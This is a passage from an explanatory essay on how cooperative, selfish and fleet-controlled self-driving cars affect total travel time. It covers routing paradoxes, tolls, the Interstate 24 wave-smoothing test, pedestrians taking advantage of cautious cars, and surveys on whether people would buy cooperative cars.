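| S to E (the direct road) | 18.3 + f |

We can solve this example by hand. With only selfish drivers, every trip takes 13.89 minutes. About 44% of drivers use the shortcut, 53% go through B alone and 3% through A alone. Nobody takes the direct road, because it is more than 4 minutes slower.

A cooperative car takes the route that adds the least to everyone's total travel time, including the delay it causes others. The direct road adds 18.30 minutes. The route through A alone adds 18.78 minutes and the other old routes add more, so the car takes the direct road.

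That comparison assumes that nobody else changes route. But selfish drivers respond to the space the car leaves, and some switch to the shortcut, which causes a lot of delay on both of the links it joins. After they adjust, taking the car off the old routes cuts the total by only 18.27 minutes. The car adds 18.30 minutes on the direct road, so the total goes up.

Yi and Wei use the same comparison in their condition for deterioration. With linear delays and a small share of cooperative cars, total travel time rises if a cooperative car loses more time by taking the slow route than all other drivers together save once they have adjusted. Here the detour adds 4.41 minutes to a cooperative car's trip and saves the other drivers a combined 4.38 minutes.

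In this example the total rises until about 4.5% of cars are cooperative, close to Yi and Wei's figure of around 5%. At that point the selfish drivers' trips take 13.70 minutes, slightly less than before, while the cooperative cars' trips take 18.35. The shortcut carries 45% of all traffic, up from 44%, even though there are fewer selfish drivers to use it.

However, the average trip time has risen by less than 0.1%. If every car were cooperative, it would fall to 12.97 minutes, 6.6% below its level when every car is selfish, and nobody would use the direct road. The harm is therefore much smaller than the possible gain. The passengers in the first cooperative cars would have more reason to complain, because their trips take about a third longer without benefiting the group.

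In the original version of the example, the direct road takes 11 + 7f minutes, and some selfish drivers already use it. Total travel time falls overall as the share of cooperative cars grows, although it stays flat over some ranges. We calculate that the average trip drops from 12.6 minutes with no cooperative cars to 11.8 minutes when all cars are cooperative. A small change to one road can therefore determine whether the first cooperative cars reduce total travel time.

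Central control doesn't fix this by itself. Yi and Wei prove that if delay curves are convex, meaning that each extra car adds at least as much delay as the last, a controller that routes all the cooperative cars together reaches the same equilibrium as cars that decide separately. Their controller treats the human drivers' routes as fixed, whereas the one in Wang and colleagues' model routes its cars first and predicts how the humans will respond. Such a controller could always leave its cars on the routes that selfish drivers would have taken, so it never has to increase total delay. But it needs an accurate model of how thousands of people will change their routes.

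### Tolls that some drivers ignore

The same problem arises with tolls when drivers differ in how much they care about money. *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (Brown and Marden, 2019) gives an example with a shortcut and a direct road that always takes 3 minutes. Without tolls, half the traffic goes through A and half through B, and every trip takes 2 minutes.

The city then charges a marginal-cost toll on the two links that slow with traffic. Half the drivers ignore the toll, perhaps because their employers pay it. These drivers all take the shortcut, which uses both tolled links, and their trips still take 2 minutes. For the other half, an outer route would now take 2 minutes and carry a toll worth at least another minute to them, so they take the direct road, which takes 3 minutes. The average trip rises from 2 minutes to 2.5.

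A driver who responds fully to this toll makes the same choices as a cooperative car, so the example also describes traffic in which half the cars are cooperative. Total travel time rises by 25%, far more than in Yi and Wei's example, so we can't assume the damage will always be negligible.

Brown and Marden prove that changing the toll formula can't remove this risk everywhere. They consider formulas that set each road's toll from its own traffic and delay curve, without using a map of the rest of the network. The marginal-cost toll is one of these. They measure the risk by the highest possible value of

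total travel time with the toll / total travel time without it

A value above 1 means that the toll makes at least one network worse. If some drivers may be almost indifferent to tolls, any formula of this kind that lowers the worst price of anarchy across all networks also has a value above 1. Safe formulas exist for networks of parallel roads, and all are variants of the marginal-cost toll.

This result covers every possible road network, but a city needs tolls only for its own. If it had exact data on its traffic and on how much drivers value their time, it could calculate fixed tolls that lead to the best outcome. If any of that data is wrong, the tolls are no longer guaranteed to do so. The city would be sensible to simulate the toll on its roads, under different assumptions about who will ignore it, before charging anyone.

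### Smoothing waves on Interstate 24

Cooperation is hard in route choice because anyone can take the space a cooperative car leaves. A car has more influence over the drivers directly behind it, who have to follow at its speed unless they change lanes. In dense traffic, one driver may brake a little, the next brakes harder, and the disturbance grows into a wave of stopping and starting that wastes fuel, even without an accident or roadworks.

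*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes an experiment with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre circular track. Stop-and-go waves formed while people drove normally, and controlling the speed of a single car damped them. But the track had one lane and no exits, so nobody could overtake the controlled car or cut in front of it.

A much larger test took place on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, in November 2022. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe the control system in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*. Its software controlled the speed of 100 ordinary Nissans, Cadillacs and Toyotas but didn't steer them. The cars drove in the morning rush hour from 14 to 18 November, according to *A Roadmap For Flow Smoothing Via Connected And Automated Vehicles (CAV) In California*, a research note from Caltrans, California's transport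 department.

A central planner combined reports from the 100 cars with commercial traffic data, which was delayed by about three minutes. It then sent each car a target speed meant to reduce fuel use and let more vehicles through. Software in each car decided how closely to follow that target based on the surrounding traffic. In 97 of the cars, the software did this by changing the factory cruise control settings, as if a driver were pressing the buttons on the steering wheel. The factory system still kept a safe distance.

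Lee and colleagues trained this software by reinforcement learning. Its reward at each step was

1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v*)² − c₃ × average fuel use − c₄ × (1 if the gap ahead is too small or too large)

Here a is the car's acceleration, v is its speed, v* is the planner's target, and the four coefficients set the weights. The fuel term averages over several vehicles, so the objective is partly a group one. In training, the controlled car followed a recorded human driver, and a line of simulated drivers followed the controlled car. A car that absorbs a wave instead of passing it on can save fuel for the drivers behind.

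The last term discourages the car from leaving a very long gap, which would be the easiest way to drive smoothly. INFORMS (2023), a professional society for operations research, notes that large gaps could anger other drivers or let them cut in. The designers also kept the speed setting between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's recent average, partly to make its behaviour socially acceptable.

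Along 4.2 miles of the motorway, 276 roadside cameras recorded the traffic and tracked every vehicle in every lane, according to *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026). Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues used these recordings to study one controlled car in one of the four lanes (*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, 2023). They report that the car reduced both the oscillations in speed over time and the differences in speed between vehicles.

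This evidence is valuable because it comes from a real motorway where nobody else had agreed to cooperate. It also suggests that smoothing, unlike better routing, doesn't need most cars to take part. But traffic varies from morning to morning, and nobody can rerun the same rush hour without the controlled car, so we can't rule out that a wave would have faded anyway. We also can't infer from one car's result how much 100 cars achieved among thousands.

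Smoother driving is also not necessarily faster. Lee and colleagues chose among their controllers in simulation, looking for better fuel economy in stop-and-go traffic without any loss of speed or throughput. They looked for higher throughput only at bottlenecks. The test is therefore evidence that cooperative driving can reduce waves, and probably fuel use, but it is weak evidence about total travel time.

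### Cars that people know will yield

Pedestrians can exploit a self-driving car's caution, just as drivers do when they cut into a gap. Adam Millard-Ball analysed this using game theory in 2018. A pedestrian normally hesitates to step in front of a car because the driver may be distracted, drunk or unwilling to stop. If she knows that a self-driving car will always stop, she can cross whenever she likes. His model suggests that pedestrians could act with impunity and that self-driving cars would be slow in busy city streets, which might put people off using them.

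A self-driving car that stops more reliably than human drivers can change how pedestrians behave, even if its designers only wanted to avoid hitting them. Suppose, as an invented example, that stepping out saves a pedestrian 20 seconds, and that she would accept a one in 500,000 chance of being hit to save that time. She would wait if one human driver in 10,000 fails to stop, but would cross in front of a self-driving car that fails once in 10 million times.

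This can benefit the group. If the car's passenger loses 8 seconds and the pedestrian saves 20, they save 12 seconds overall. Millard-Ball thought that self-driving cars might encourage a shift towards neighbourhoods designed for people on foot. But if five more cars are waiting behind, the six passengers lose 48 seconds in total, which is more than the pedestrian saves. Like a selfish driver with a queue behind her, the pedestrian has no reason to consider that loss.

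Later evidence fits parts of the model. The simulated Tartu cars yielded far more often to pedestrians who walked out than to those who waited at the kerb. A person who met such cars every day would soon learn to walk out. In the autumn of 2024, a Waymo passenger in San Francisco posted a video of two men who stood in front of her car and asked for her phone number while the car waited. A human driver might have driven round them or frightened them off.

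Waymo's shift to more assertive driving may reduce how often people take advantage of its cars. A car can go first when it has priority and edge forward to show that it intends to move. But it can't credibly threaten to hit anyone, and it shouldn't be able to. Fines seem a better way to deter people from deliberately blocking traffic than making the cars less careful.

We have anecdotes about exploitation but no good measurement of how common it is. Most people don't step into traffic just because they can, and many may not trust the car enough to try. The simulations of altruistic cars at motorway merges can't show how common exploitation is either, because their simulated human drivers followed fixed rules and never learned to take advantage of the cars.

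### Fleets that serve their own company

A car can also cooperate with a narrower group than everyone on the road. RouteRL, a simulation framework from the COeXISTENCE project, lets researchers choose whose travel time a self-driving car counts. The car minimises a weighted sum of its own travel time and the average travel times for its own group, for other groups, and for all traffic.

| Behaviour | Own time | Own group | Other groups | All traffic |
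|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Collaborative | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Social | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Altruistic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Competitive | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Malicious | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

To try these weights on the bridge and freeway, suppose nine of the 15 cars belong to one company and the other six have selfish human drivers. If the fleet cars are selfish, each chooses its own route. Otherwise, the company chooses how many of its cars take the bridge to get the lowest sum for the whole fleet.

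| Fleet | Fleet cars on the bridge | Each human driver's minutes | Fleet's total | Everyone's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 4 | 10 | 90 | 150 |
| Collaborative | 2 | 8 | 86 | 134 |
| Social | 1 | 7 | 87 | 129 |
| Altruistic | 0 | 6 | 90 | 126 |
| Competitive | 4 | 10 | 90 | 150 |
| Malicious | 4 or more | 10 | 90 | 150 |

The collaborative fleet helps everyone by limiting delays to its own cars, as did the company that owned two of the four cars on the network with the shortcut. It achieves two thirds of the possible reduction in total travel time. Each human driver saves 2 minutes, while the fleet saves less than half a minute per car.

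The competitive fleet could gain the same 4 minutes but gives them up to make the human drivers lose 12. A company might find that worthwhile if slow private trips brought it more customers. The malicious fleet does no more harm than this, but only because the freeway is always available. On a network without such an alternative, it could do much more harm.

In *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers in the context of route choice* (2025), Jamróz and colleagues simulated a choice between two routes, with a coordinated fleet replacing some of the human drivers. The remaining human drivers benefited when the fleet pursued some goals and were worse off day after day when it pursued others. The fleet differed from the human drivers only in its ability to coordinate, so the harm didn't come from faster cars or better information about the road. The researchers concluded that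 some regulation might become necessary.

A real company probably wouldn't use any of these weights directly, because it wants profit. Hou and colleagues model two limits that a regulator might place on such a company. One is a cap on the self-driving share of its fleet, and the other is a factor that limits how much longer a trip with a customer on board may take than the fastest route. With a factor of 1.2, a trip that could take 20 minutes may take up to 24. This limit would protect passengers from the long detour in Yi and Wei's example, but it would also rule out some detours that help other people.

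An observer on the street would find it hard to tell which goal a fleet follows. At the bridge, a selfish fleet and a competitive one behave identically, and a collaborative fleet can look public-spirited. A regulator would have to inspect the objective or test the software in a simulator where helping the company and helping everyone else require different choices.

### Who would choose a cooperative car?

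A fleet operator can send a car on a slower route without asking the passenger each time, but a private buyer who dislikes such routes can choose a different car. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan studied this conflict between individual and group interests in the case of crashes in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), using six online surveys in the United States. In one survey, 76% of participants said it would be more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

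People were much less keen to buy such a car. They preferred one that would protect them and their families, although they wanted other people to own cars that minimised deaths. They also disliked the idea of the government imposing the rule. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without this regulation and 21 with it. The researchers warned that regulation could therefore lead to more deaths by delaying the adoption of safer cars.

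The Moral Machine experiment, which Rahwan's group published in 2018, collected about 40 million choices from people around the world. Participants showed a strong general preference for saving more lives. This supports the first half of the earlier result with far more data, but participants judged what a car should do, not which one they would buy. They were also volunteers who came to a website, so they didn't represent their countries' populations.

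Julian De Freitas and colleagues objected in 2020 that these dilemmas are a poor guide to designing cars, because a car will very rarely face a forced choice between two deaths and could hardly recognise one in time to act. This is a strong objection to programming cars around such cases. It does less to weaken the finding about buyers, because people can refuse a car over a situation that will probably never happen. The bigger problem with that finding is that the surveys measured what people said about a product few of them had ever used.

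Delays are less serious than crashes but more frequent, which could make cooperation easier or harder to sell. Most passengers would never notice losing a second at a merge. But cooperative cars give up time every day, so their owners would have regular evidence of the time they lose.

In the bridge example with nine altruistic cars, the freeway still takes 10 minutes and the bridge takes 6. An owner who switches her car to selfish routing gets home in 7 minutes instead of 10, but adds a minute to the trip of each of the six drivers already on the bridge. The more cooperative cars there are, up to ten, the faster the bridge becomes and the more time each owner could save by leaving the scheme. Goodwill alone is therefore unlikely to keep the number of cooperative cars above the threshold where cooperation starts to work.

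A rule that covered every car would remove this temptation and could also spread the benefit among drivers. If all 15 drivers had to follow the best plan and took turns on the bridge, each would use it one day in three, and each driver's trips would average 8.3 minutes instead of 10. People may accept a rule like this more readily than one that could kill them, but we can't tell from surveys about fatal crashes whether they would.
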